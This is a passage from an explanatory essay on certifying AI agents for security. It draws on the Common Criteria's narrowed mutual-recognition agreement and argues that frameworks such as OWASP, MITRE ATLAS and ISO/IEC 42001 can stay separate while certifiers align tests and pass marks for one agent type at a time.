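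In 2014, the member countries narrowed the agreement because they had learned that a common language and accredited laboratories weren't enough to make certificates comparable. They would recognise the higher levels only for products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, which is a shared set of requirements and tests for one type of product. For all other products, they would recognise certificates only up to the second level.

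AI certifiers could start with a narrow agreement like the one the Common Criteria governments took 16 years to reach. A profile for agents that read email, for example, might fix the agent's tools and the test procedure. Certifiers could then recognise each other's results for that type of agent, and add other types as they wrote profiles for them. Recognition is harder for AI than it was for the earlier products, because the test attacks would have to change much more often than they do for a firewall, and an agent's owner would need a quick way to repeat the tests after an update.

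### Frameworks that need not merge

Many of the frameworks can stay separate without much harm, because they serve different people. A developer looking for a fix will find OWASP's lists more useful than ATLAS, while a board that wants to know whether anyone is responsible for AI risks will find ISO/IEC 42001 more useful than either. A single document for all these readers would be long, and each of them would ignore most of it.

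The frameworks also need to change at different speeds. MITRE can add a technique soon after somebody demonstrates it, while an international standard takes years because many countries have to agree. A merged framework would either fall behind the attacks or change too often for a company to plan an audit around it. Separate groups also catch each other's omissions, as Kiribuchi and colleagues did when they found attacks missing from both ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy.

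Van der Veer says MOSAIC is meant to connect existing frameworks, not to build another, and Zenity also recommends coordinating frameworks rather than consolidating them. Both have a stake in frameworks that this approach would preserve, but their argument for coordination holds for documents that people use to find and describe weaknesses.

Differences between certificates matter much more than differences between frameworks, because a buyer may have to compare certificates from two suppliers. The hospital loses little if OWASP and MITRE never agree on a single list of attacks, but it loses more if Birch and a rival both have certified mail agents whose certifiers ran different tests and set different pass marks. Certifiers could agree on tests and pass marks for one type of agent at a time, without waiting for agreement on everything else.
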